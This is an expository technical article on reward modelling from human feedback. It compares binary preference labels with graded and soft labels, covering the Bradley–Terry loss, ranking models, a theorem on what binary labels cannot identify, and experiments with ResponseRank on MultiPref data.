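# Graded and soft preference labels in reward modelling, compared with binary rankings

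## Reward models and the binary comparison

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one candidate answer, called an output here, and gives that output a single score. Developers of language models train it on human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, because the later stages of training require judgements on far more text than people could read. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They gathered about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, and the reward model then scored a million generated summaries.

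Those judgements usually reach the training code as binary labels, which record only which of two outputs a rater preferred. Raters can also state how sure they are, how much better one output is, or how they would divide points among several outputs. An answer with more than two levels is a graded label. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 used as the training target for the probability that the first output is preferred. Most methods for using graded and soft labels modify the recipe for binary labels.

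### From a rater's choice to a score

The general procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing the InstructGPT models, describes it in three steps. First, hired raters write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them. Next, the fine-tuned model produces several outputs for each prompt, raters indicate which they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make outputs that the reward model scores highly more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

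The reward model starts as a language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that produces one number. The network scores each output in a pair separately, and only the training loss compares the two scores.

The scores can also be used without reinforcement learning, to choose among several answers. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with the help of a web browser, sampled 64 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the result to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the same kind of preference pairs without a separate reward model.

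### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the one depends on the other. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the reward gap. The model then puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

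P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Because only differences matter, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the InstructGPT developers shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

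Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, with y as the target probability that A wins, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −y log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

A binary label sets y to 1 or 0. If the rater chose A, the second term is zero and the loss is −log σ(Δ). Its slope with respect to the gap Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so each training step pushes the gap upward in proportion to the probability the model still gives to B.

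When the reward gap between A and B is already 1 in A's favour, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A with probability 0.73. If a rater does choose A, the loss is 0.31 and its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27, so training widens the gap further. The table shows the same pair as the gap grows.

| Reward gap Δ | Predicted probability of A | Loss | Upward force |
|---|---|---|---|
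| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The gradient pushing the two scores apart shrinks as the gap between them grows, but it never reaches zero. For this one pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. This is true whether A was much better than B or the rater could barely choose between them, because the label doesn't indicate how large the gap should be.

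Conflicting labels limit the gap. If three of four raters choose A, each of their labels contributes a gradient of 1 − σ(Δ) that widens the gap, while the fourth contributes a gradient of σ(Δ) that narrows it. These balance where σ(Δ) = 3/4, at a gap of about 1.1. When each pair has only one label, opposite labels on similar pairs have a similar effect, because a single network scores every response. This holds only while the network can't fit each pair separately, so developers usually stop training early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives one pass through the data as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting.

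Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the right choice is obvious. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 σ(Δ) + 0.05, which can't rise above 0.95. This mainly weakens the effect of surprising labels. If a rater picks the lower-scoring output at a gap of 5, the gradient pulling the gap down has size 0.99 under the plain model but only about 0.11 under this one. The gap can still grow without limit, because a single label that agrees with the model pushes it upward at every finite value, only slightly less strongly than before.

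### Rankings of several outputs

Reading a long prompt takes time, and a rater who has read it may as well judge more than two outputs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. For three outputs,

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C)).

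If outputs A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49. With two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used only the first factor. Its raters picked the best of four outputs and left the other three unordered. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. The developers split each ranking into all its pairs, giving 6 binary labels for four outputs and 36 for nine, and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair.

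Those 36 labels give much less information than 36 independent ones, because they come from one person in one sitting and each output appears in eight of them. When the developers shuffled the pairs into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem. The full Plackett–Luce loss has also had some use, and Lambert mentions the early open models Starling 7B and 34B. Whether it is split into pairs or used whole, a ranking records the order of the outputs but not how much better one is than the next, so the second-placed output may be nearly as good as the first or far worse.

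### Why comparisons displaced scores

Christiano and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games rather than text, asked people for comparisons instead of training the network to predict a score, such as a mark out of ten. They did so mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. In Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments with language, raters also struggled to draw fine quantitative distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number.

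Both are reports from practice, and the controlled evidence concerns a different question. Christiano and colleagues ran a version in which a program supplied the true reward of each clip and the network learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than a sign, neither approach won consistently. No human gave a score in either arm, so the test shows that comparisons can be easier to learn from but does not measure how reliably people score. Ziegler and colleagues, also on synthetic tasks, made the weaker claim that comparisons were "almost as useful" as numbers, which implies that accurate numbers were still slightly more useful.

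Absolute ratings were still used for evaluation. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings, but raters also scored the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 7 when the developers evaluated finished models.

### One judgement per pair

Most projects spend their labelling budget on new pairs rather than on repeat labels for the same pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, but kept a shared pool of questions, 10 to 20% of each rater's work, to check raters against one another. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the Anthropic project behind the early Claude models, in which the person holding the conversation picked one of two replies at each turn and continued from there. This produced about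 160,000 comparisons, normally with one label each.

In the shared pool, two of Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed on a pair 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team still preferred to label more pairs. That may well have been the right decision for the reward model's accuracy. But most datasets have only one rater per pair, so they can't contain a split like the three-to-one vote that set the gap at 1.1 in the example above. Any information about how close the call was has to come from that one rater, and several early projects asked for it.

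### What early projects recorded and what they used

| Project | What a rater could record | What reached the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | One clip better, both equal, or unable to compare | The choice; "equal" as half and half; incomparable pairs left out |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The best of four outputs | The choice |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Confidence on a 9-point scale | The direction |
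| *WebGPT* | Five levels, from "A much better" to "B much better" | Three levels: better, worse, equal |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine outputs | The direction of every pair |
| Bai and colleagues | Preference strength, on a row of buttons | The direction, without the weakest preferences |

The half-and-half entry in the first row is already a soft label. Christiano and colleagues stored every judgement as two numbers that add up to 1, so the loss handled "equally good" without a special case.

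Stiennon and colleagues used the confidence ratings outside the loss, to choose between finished reward models. For each rater, they worked out the confidence level above which that rater could be expected to agree with the researchers 80% of the time, and they compared the models on a validation set of labels above that level. Removing the less confident labels from the training data made the reward model worse, although those labels were less useful for training than confident ones.

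Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest available preference, and gave the rest equal weight. This may not contradict the earlier result, though it seems to, because the weakest preferences probably included many pairs on which the rater had no preference at all. There was no button for a tie, and the instructions told raters to press a button near the middle when two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems, so as not to teach the assistant bad habits.

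*WebGPT* collected much more information from raters than it used to train its reward model. Raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They judged how trustworthy the references were, marked individual claims as supported or not, and compared the two answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict on a five-level scale. Training used only that verdict, with "much better" and "better" merged. The team tried having the reward model predict some of the other annotations as a side task, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

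### Current practice

The interfaces have changed little since then. *RewardBench* (2024), a public test of reward models, says that annotators most commonly see two outputs side by side and either choose a win, loss or tie, or rate the strength of their preference on a scale. A Bradley–Terry model is then trained on their answers. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint for a tie, so annotators must favour one output.

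In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert still describes reducing graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training as the most common practice. According to Lambert, developers have used the size of the preference to improve reward models, but no standard method has emerged; Meta built it into the loss for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3. Even datasets of absolute ratings tend to be converted into binary pairs. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, each output was scored separately, and the best one was then paired with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law", but says that almost everyone trains on binary pairs and keeps the ratings separately.

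It is hard to check how far this holds inside the largest companies. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Nvidia's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent public sets of human preferences.

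## What a binary label leaves out

A binary label leaves out how much better one output was, how sure the rater felt, whether other raters would have agreed, and whether the rater would have called the two outputs equal. The first of these, preference strength, affects training the most.

### Strength, doubt, disagreement and ties

Suppose a rater strongly prefers output A to output C but only weakly prefers A to B. If the rater's preferences follow a single scale, B is better than C, although nobody compared them. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) use this example in *ResponseRank* to argue that preference strength helps a reward model even where only the order of outputs matters. If A is 3 points above C and 1 point above B, for instance, then B is 2 points above C. The binary labels "A over C" and "A over B" don't show whether B or C is better.

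Raters' doubt matters because the labels they are unsure of are more often wrong. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) calculate how often labels are correct under simple assumptions. They assume that the quality of a language model's outputs to a prompt follows a bell curve, and that raters make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality. With moderately discerning raters, about 67% of labels are correct. Doubling either the raters' discernment or the spread of quality raises this to 78%. The wrong labels are mostly on close pairs, but a binary dataset doesn't identify them.

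Disagreement among raters is common, and much of it isn't error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They excluded pairs on which every rater reported a tie or a slight preference, and found that raters disagreed about which output was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In a hand-checked sample, most disagreements involved matters such as length, format or a vague prompt. For example, one prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer.

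Developers who have several votes per pair often keep only the majority's choice, so a vote of three to one becomes the same label as a vote of four to none. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on such labels from MultiPref and recorded the probability it gave to whichever output it favoured, which can't fall below 0.5. The average was 0.79 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority and 0.66 on pairs that most raters had called ties. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. With either kind of training, the model favoured one output about as firmly on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs they agreed on.

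Reducing each pair of outputs to its majority choice can also change which output ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model with a free score for every output ranks outputs by their average share of the votes. If developers reduce the pairs to majority choices beforehand, the ranking depends on how many comparisons each output wins. Suppose output X beats each of three rivals with 51% of the votes, and one of those rivals, Y, beats the other two with 90%. Y has the higher average share, 76% against 51%, but X ranks first on majority choices because it wins all three of its comparisons.

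*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that if raters must pick between outputs they consider equal, and choose at random, the fitted reward gaps shrink towards zero.

### The Whitfill–Slocum theorem

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, no training method that uses only binary labels can always find the language model its developer would most prefer.

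- **The preference.** The developer has a preference order over whole language models, each of which assigns every prompt a probability distribution over outputs. The order is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence: if one model is better than another, mixing both with a third in the same proportion keeps it better. Together these conditions mean that the developer ranks models as if by adding up a value for each output on each prompt, weighted by how likely the model is to produce it.
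- **The data.** The dataset holds any number of records, each with a prompt, two outputs and the one the developer prefers for that prompt. The labels contain no mistakes.
- **The method.** A training method takes the dataset and a set of feasible models and returns one of them. The set is limited because training keeps a model close to its starting point and because a network can't represent every possible behaviour.
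- **The standard of success.** The method must return the best feasible model for every possible preference order and every feasible set.

The proof requires only two feasible models that differ on two prompts, with model A better on one and model B better on the other. Two developers agree about which output is better on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Their binary labels are identical, so any method that uses only these labels must return the same model to both developers, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

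Whitfill and Slocum use three prompts to illustrate the problem. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second developer in the table is added here to complete the argument.

| Prompt | Better model | Value to developer 1 | Value to developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.2 |
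| First style question | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second style question | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall | | A better by 99.6 | B better by 0.2 |

Both developers supply one label favouring A and two favouring B. A reward model that learned a gap of 2 from each label would give A 2 points and B 4, which suits the second developer but badly misleads the first.

Binary labels don't determine the exchange rate between prompts, which is how much one prompt counts relative to another. Whitfill and Slocum show that a developer's values are fixed up to one common multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt. Binary labels would stay the same if every prompt had its own multiplier, so the medical question could count for 500 times as much as a style question or exactly as much. The proof holds even if the two developers agree about every gamble between outputs to the same prompt, so knowing the relative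 strength of all preferences within each prompt still wouldn't determine the exchange rate.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often training goes wrong or by how much. A method could use outside knowledge that medical errors matter more than style, which would serve most developers well, but that knowledge wouldn't come from the labels. The theorem also depends on the limit on feasible models, because the weights would make no difference if training could produce the best output on every prompt at once.

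Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training involves trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss. Overfitting or mistaken labels could explain part of that, so the result is weak evidence that improving on one prompt required getting worse on another.

### Recovering strength from choice frequencies

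The most important objection is to the premise that labels contain no mistakes. Real raters are inconsistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model their inconsistency indicates how strong their preferences are, because each share of wins corresponds to one reward gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states generally that noisy comparisons of this kind reveal the size of differences, while noiseless ones reveal only order. If the Bradley–Terry model held on one scale for all prompts, and every pair had enough labels, a developer could calculate the exchange rate from the labels and the theorem would not apply.

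Most pairs have only one label, though, which isn't enough to estimate how often people prefer one answer to the other. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. It had collected 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each output appears in only one comparison.

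Repeated labels on the same pair would help only over a limited range of reward gaps. In the medical example, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much as the style improvement. If the medical correction has a reward gap of 5, about one rater in 150 will choose the wrong output, which is measurable. The style improvement then has a gap of 0.01 and wins 50.25% of the time, and it would take about 40,000 labels on that pair to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point. If the style gap were large enough to measure easily, the medical gap would be so large that no rater would ever choose the wrong output.

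A reward model can partly make up for the lack of repeated labels on each pair by pooling similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true reward differences, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth relation between text and reward. But their error bound grows as the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. When two rewards differ by 4, a small error in the probability causes an error in the estimated difference about 14 times as large as it would if the rewards were equal. They therefore recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. A large difference could then be estimated by adding up smaller ones, provided that the dataset contains outputs of intermediate quality.

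All of this assumes that how often annotators prefer a response reflects how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample with two corrections, one to an obvious spelling error and one to dangerous medical advice. Annotators would prefer both corrected versions nearly every time, so the Bradley–Terry model would score the corrections as equally important.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model the ease of a comparison as the difference in value between the options divided by how dissimilar they are. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, as with a text and the same text minus a typo. Their experiments used goods with several attributes, lotteries and delayed payments. When a choice was repeated, people were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer if it involved the hardest trade-offs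 than if it involved the easiest. The experiments did not involve judging text, but choosing between a thorough answer and a concise one also involves a trade-off.

The typo leads the Bradley–Terry model to a wrong prediction. Suppose output A contains a typo, A′ is the corrected version, and B is a different answer that raters find exactly as good as A. If A′ beats A 99% of the time, the model scores A′ 4.6 higher than A. B has the same score as A, so the model predicts that A′ will also beat B 99% of the time. But the typo would hardly affect a choice between two quite different answers. Any model that predicts choices from one score per output has this problem. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes the more general models that economists use, in which the difficulty of the comparison also affects the choice.

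The theorem covers one developer's preferences, but frequencies also usually combine the choices of different people. Suppose 70% of raters think A is better than B by 3 points and 30% think it is worse by 10. If each rater chooses as a Bradley–Terry model assumes, A wins 67% of the votes and the fitted model puts it 0.7 points ahead, even though the raters' average puts it 0.9 points behind. The votes would look the same if every rater thought A was better by 0.7. Halpern and colleagues show that such cases exist for every choice model in which the probability of choosing an output isn't linear in its lead. An even split may likewise come from indifference or from two groups with strong opposing views.

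They also report a limit on what any method can achieve with one comparison per rater. In the worst case, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward grows at least in proportion to how consistently raters choose the output they value more. This fits the idea that noise in raters' choices carries information about the strength of their preferences, since more consistent raters reveal less about that strength. The limit comes partly from asking each person only once. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two binary comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and their proportions.

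### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate preference strengths if the aim is to find good outputs, because any scoring that preserves the true order is enough. This is correct when a developer samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the best, as *WebGPT* did with 64, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 300.

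Reinforcement learning can also work well with order alone. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced these normalised rewards with evenly spaced values based on rank, from 2 for the best output to −2 for the worst. In tests on summarisation and chat with language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the rank-based version at most checkpoints, with a peak win rate of about 60%. The rank-based version also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Part of the speed may come from larger updates, because with eight outputs per prompt the rank values have a mean square 1.7 times as large as GRPO's.

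The experiment shows that when a reward model has learned from binary comparisons, the order of its scores can be a better guide than their size. It doesn't show that accurate preference strengths would be useless, and GRPO was already discarding how large the reward gaps on one prompt were relative to those on another. It converts rewards of 0 and 100 for two outputs to −1 and +1, and does the same to rewards of 0 and 0.2. A developer who collected perfect strength labels and then trained with GRPO would lose much of their benefit in this conversion.

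Other experiments favour keeping the size of reward gaps. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation produced better and more varied answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise when a group's outputs are nearly equal. For image generators, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that training on the reward gaps among several images beat training on which image was best, on all five measures.

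The strength of a preference matters even for a single prompt when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ideal result multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β controls how strongly training favours high reward. If two outputs start out equally likely and β is 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% when the reward gap is 1 and 98% when the gap is 4, although the ranking is the same in both cases.

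Kaufmann and colleagues add the case of uncertain outcomes. One model might always give a mediocre answer, while another gives a good answer 95% of the time and a dangerous one otherwise. If the mediocre answer is worth 0 and the good one 1, the risky model is better on average only if the dangerous answer is worth more than −19. Knowing only that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats dangerous is therefore not enough to choose between the models. Language models normally sample their answers, so a developer choosing between two of them faces this kind of uncertainty on every prompt.

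### Why confidence is not a substitute

Asking raters how sure they are captures some of their doubt, but the theorem still applies. A rater may be 99% sure both that the corrected dose is better and that the corrected spelling is better. If the two developers in the proof also report their confidence, their datasets can still be identical. Confidence gives some information about the strength of a preference when raters hesitate over small differences, but, like choice frequencies, it reaches a ceiling once the better output is obvious.

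When raters say how strongly they prefer a response, their answers are comparable across prompts only if "much better" means the same amount of improvement in a medical answer as in an answer about style. Whitfill and Slocum wanted a unit that stays the same across prompts, so they asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement.

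## Confidence, strength and agreement: three meanings of a graded answer

A graded label can measure three things. Confidence is how sure a rater is of their verdict. Preference strength is how much better the rater thinks one output is than the other. Agreement is the share of raters who prefer the same output. Each can be high while another is low, but they are easy to confuse because they often rise and fall together.

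Suppose two outputs are identical except that one contains a typo. The raters all agree on which is better and are sure of it, but the difference is tiny. Now suppose two outputs give rival diagnoses for the same symptoms. One is right and the other could lead to serious harm, but a rater without medical training can do little better than guess. Finally, suppose one output tells a joke about a politician and the other politely declines. Every rater is sure of their answer, but half find the joke far better and half find it far worse.

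| Case | Each rater's confidence | Preference strength | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | High | Small | High |
| Rival diagnoses | Low | Large, whichever is right | Probably low |
| Political joke | High | Large, in opposite directions | Low |

### One reward gap for all three

A Bradley–Terry reward model represents each pair by a single number, the reward gap. A gap of 1.1 in favour of output A gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. The same gap could come from a rater who is 75% sure that A is better, from three of four raters choosing A without any doubt, or from outputs whose values really differ by 1.1 points. Nobody can tell from the learned gap alone which of these produced it.

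The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions, formalises part of this mixture. Evidence about two options builds up over time, with random noise, and drifts towards the better option at a speed v equal to the difference in value. The person decides when the total reaches a threshold a in either direction. Cautious people have a high threshold, so they take longer and choose more consistently. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the probability of choosing A is σ(2av). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2av. Choices alone therefore can't separate the rater's caution from the difference in value. A cautious rater with a threshold of 2 who sees a difference of 0.5 is as likely to choose A as a hasty rater with a threshold of 1 who sees a difference of 1.

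### Training on the wrong quantity

Suppose correcting the typo is worth 0.1 points and choosing the right diagnosis is worth 10. A rater is 99% sure about the typo and 60% sure about the diagnosis. If the developer uses these percentages as target probabilities and then treats the learned reward gaps as strengths of preference, the typo gets a gap of 4.6 and the diagnosis a gap of 0.4. Correcting the typo then counts about eleven times as much as choosing the right diagnosis.

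The rater's doubt reduces the diagnosis label's value, but by much less than that. Following the rater's choice on the diagnosis gains 10 points with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4, an average gain of 2 points. The same calculation for the typo gives about 0.1, so the diagnosis label should count about twenty times as much. A developer needs both the strength and the confidence to calculate this.

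The opposite mistake is to treat strength as confidence. The rater calls the corrected text "slightly better" and their chosen diagnosis "much better", and the developer converts these answers to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95. The reward model then learns that four raters in ten would prefer the version with the typo. It also learns that the diagnosis is nearly certain, even though the rater was close to guessing.

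When a graded answer measures agreement, an even split on the political joke gives a gap of zero, just as indifference would. A developer who mistakes the split for doubt might pay for more labels or more careful raters, neither of which would resolve the disagreement. A developer who mistakes it for indifference might let the language model tell the joke half the time, although half the audience strongly objects to it.

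### What the question asks for

The wording of the question determines which quantity a rater is supposed to report. "How sure are you that A is better?" asks for confidence, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their nine-point scale. "How much better is A?" asks for strength, and both *WebGPT* and Bai and colleagues used versions of this question. "What share of people would prefer A?" asks for a forecast of agreement.

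Some rating labels are ambiguous. Raters for MultiPref, the dataset with four judgements per pair, marked each preference as "clear" or "slight". "Slight" suggests a small difference, but "clear" can mean either a large difference or an obvious one. Correcting a typo, for example, is an obvious improvement but a small one, so either label could fit. A precise question may not fully solve this, since a rater who finds a pair hard to judge may hedge by answering "slightly better".

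Kaufmann and colleagues describe other ways to ask about strength. In one, raters move a slider whose distance from the middle is meant to be proportional to the difference in reward. In another, they sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then state how large the steps between tiers are. They might say, for example, that the step from dangerous to acceptable is twice the step from acceptable to good. A third method, DistQ, shows raters two comparisons and asks which is easier to judge. This is closer to asking about confidence, because a typo is easier to judge than competing diagnoses.

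### ResponseRank: ranking the comparisons themselves

Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to learn from rough signals of preference strength, and they used it to compare several signals on one dataset. The method requires only that, within some group of comparisons, a higher signal usually goes with a stronger preference, so it can be used without knowing how large a difference any answer represents.

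1. Divide the comparisons into groups in which the signal means the same thing, usually the work of one rater. Ten seconds may be a long time for one rater and a short time for another.
2. Write each comparison as a winner and a loser, and sort the group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an anchor at the end of the list, an imaginary comparison whose reward gap is always zero.
4. Train the reward model to make this ranking probable under the Plackett–Luce model, with reward gaps in place of the scores of single outputs.

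For a group of two comparisons, with gap Δ₁ for the stronger preference and Δ₂ for the weaker,

P(ranking) = e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) × e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1).

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor, since e⁰ = 1. Because the anchor comes last, training pushes every gap above zero, so that each winner scores higher than its loser. Training also pushes the gap for the stronger preference above the gap for the weaker one, because the stronger preference ranks higher. With one comparison in the group, the formula becomes e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry probability. Comparisons with no strength signal can therefore be included in the same training run as groups of one.

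If the reward model gives the strong preference a gap of 1.7 and the weak one a gap of 0.5, the ranking has a probability of 0.42. Swapping the two gaps lowers the probability to 0.17. The Bradley–Terry model gives both cases the same probability, because it multiplies the same two chances of winning in either order.

Using only the order protects the method from outliers and from differences in how raters use the scale. Each ranking leaves open how much stronger one preference is than another, but many rankings together can narrow this down. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, for a sufficiently rich set of items, the order of all the differences fixes the values up to the choice of zero and unit. A group can also contain comparisons from different prompts, so a ranking can provide some of the information that binary labels lack about how preference strengths compare across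 prompts. All of this depends on the signal used to rank the comparisons, and a signal that really measures confidence would put the typo near the top.

### Results on MultiPref

MultiPref has 227 raters, and two of the four judgements on each pair came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside 2,000 pairs for testing. To imitate an ordinary dataset, they randomly chose one of the four judgements on each remaining pair as the training label. They also dropped ties, which left roughly 5,800 comparisons. For each method, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 30 times, each time with a different random split.

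The comparisons were ordered by response time, by whether each rater called the preference "clear" or "slight", by agreement among the four raters, and at random as a control. The table gives average scores on RewardBench and on its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2.

| What ordered the comparisons | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
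| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Using agreement in training raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. With about 30% fewer pairs, the resulting model matched the Bradley–Terry model trained on the full set. But with a tenth of the training set, it scored 30.0, against 33.2 for Bradley–Terry.

Stated strength gained only 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that self-reports are noisy and that two levels allow rankings of at most two comparisons. Because "slight" answers outnumbered "clear" ones, a third of the comparisons could not be paired and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Short rankings can't fully explain the small gain, because agreement beat the baseline even with rankings limited to two comparisons. Stated strength carried some information,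 since it scored 5.5 points more than a random order.

The score behind the agreement result combines agreement among raters with the stated strength of their preferences. The team counted a clear preference for one output as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted preferences for the other output, and divided the total by four. A score of 0.5 can therefore come from four raters who all slightly prefer A, or from three who clearly prefer A and one who clearly prefers B.

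It also takes four judgements per pair. Matching the baseline with 70% of the pairs therefore took 2.8 times as many judgements, which saved pairs but not raters' time. The experiment doesn't show whether using the extra judgements on new pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues preferred, would have worked better. But the Bradley–Terry model improved only from 51.6 with 80% of the data to 52.6 with all of it, so more pairs of the same kind might not have helped much.

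Agreement may have helped because it taught the reward model how strong preferences are, or because it identified unreliable labels. When the raters split two against two, the randomly drawn training label is equally likely to favour either output, and ResponseRank puts that comparison near the anchor, where its gap stays small. Kaufmann and colleagues mention both effects. Either could improve results on both benchmarks, which test whether the reward model puts the better output first.

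The team also used the agreement score as a soft label, converting it to a target probability of 0.5 plus half the score. This raised performance on RewardBench 2 by only 0.5 points (p = 0.314), although it used the same four judgements. One likely reason is that the score is not a probability. When all four raters slightly prefer A, the target becomes 0.75, which implies that one rater in four would choose B, although none did. Ranking the comparisons only requires the score to put them in a sensible order.

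The benefit depends on fairly accurate agreement scores. When the team shuffled half of the scores among the comparisons, the result fell below the baseline, though rankings of two comparisons were much less affected than longer ones. Part of the improvement over Bradley–Terry on held-out MultiPref pairs may also come from less overfitting. Stopping the Bradley–Terry model after two passes through the data instead of three raised its accuracy on those pairs from 70.9% to 74.2%, slightly above what the model trained on stated strength reached in three passes. The shorter training lowered the Bradley–Terry model's score on RewardBench 2.

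Kaufmann and colleagues used ResponseRank to train simulated robots and a simulated driver, but they did not train a language model with any of these reward models. The strength signal in the simulations came from the true rewards. In the runs without added noise, ResponseRank led to a higher final reward than Bradley–Terry in three of four environments. They ran each setting only five times, and many of the differences fell within the margin of error.

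### Measuring strength apart from order

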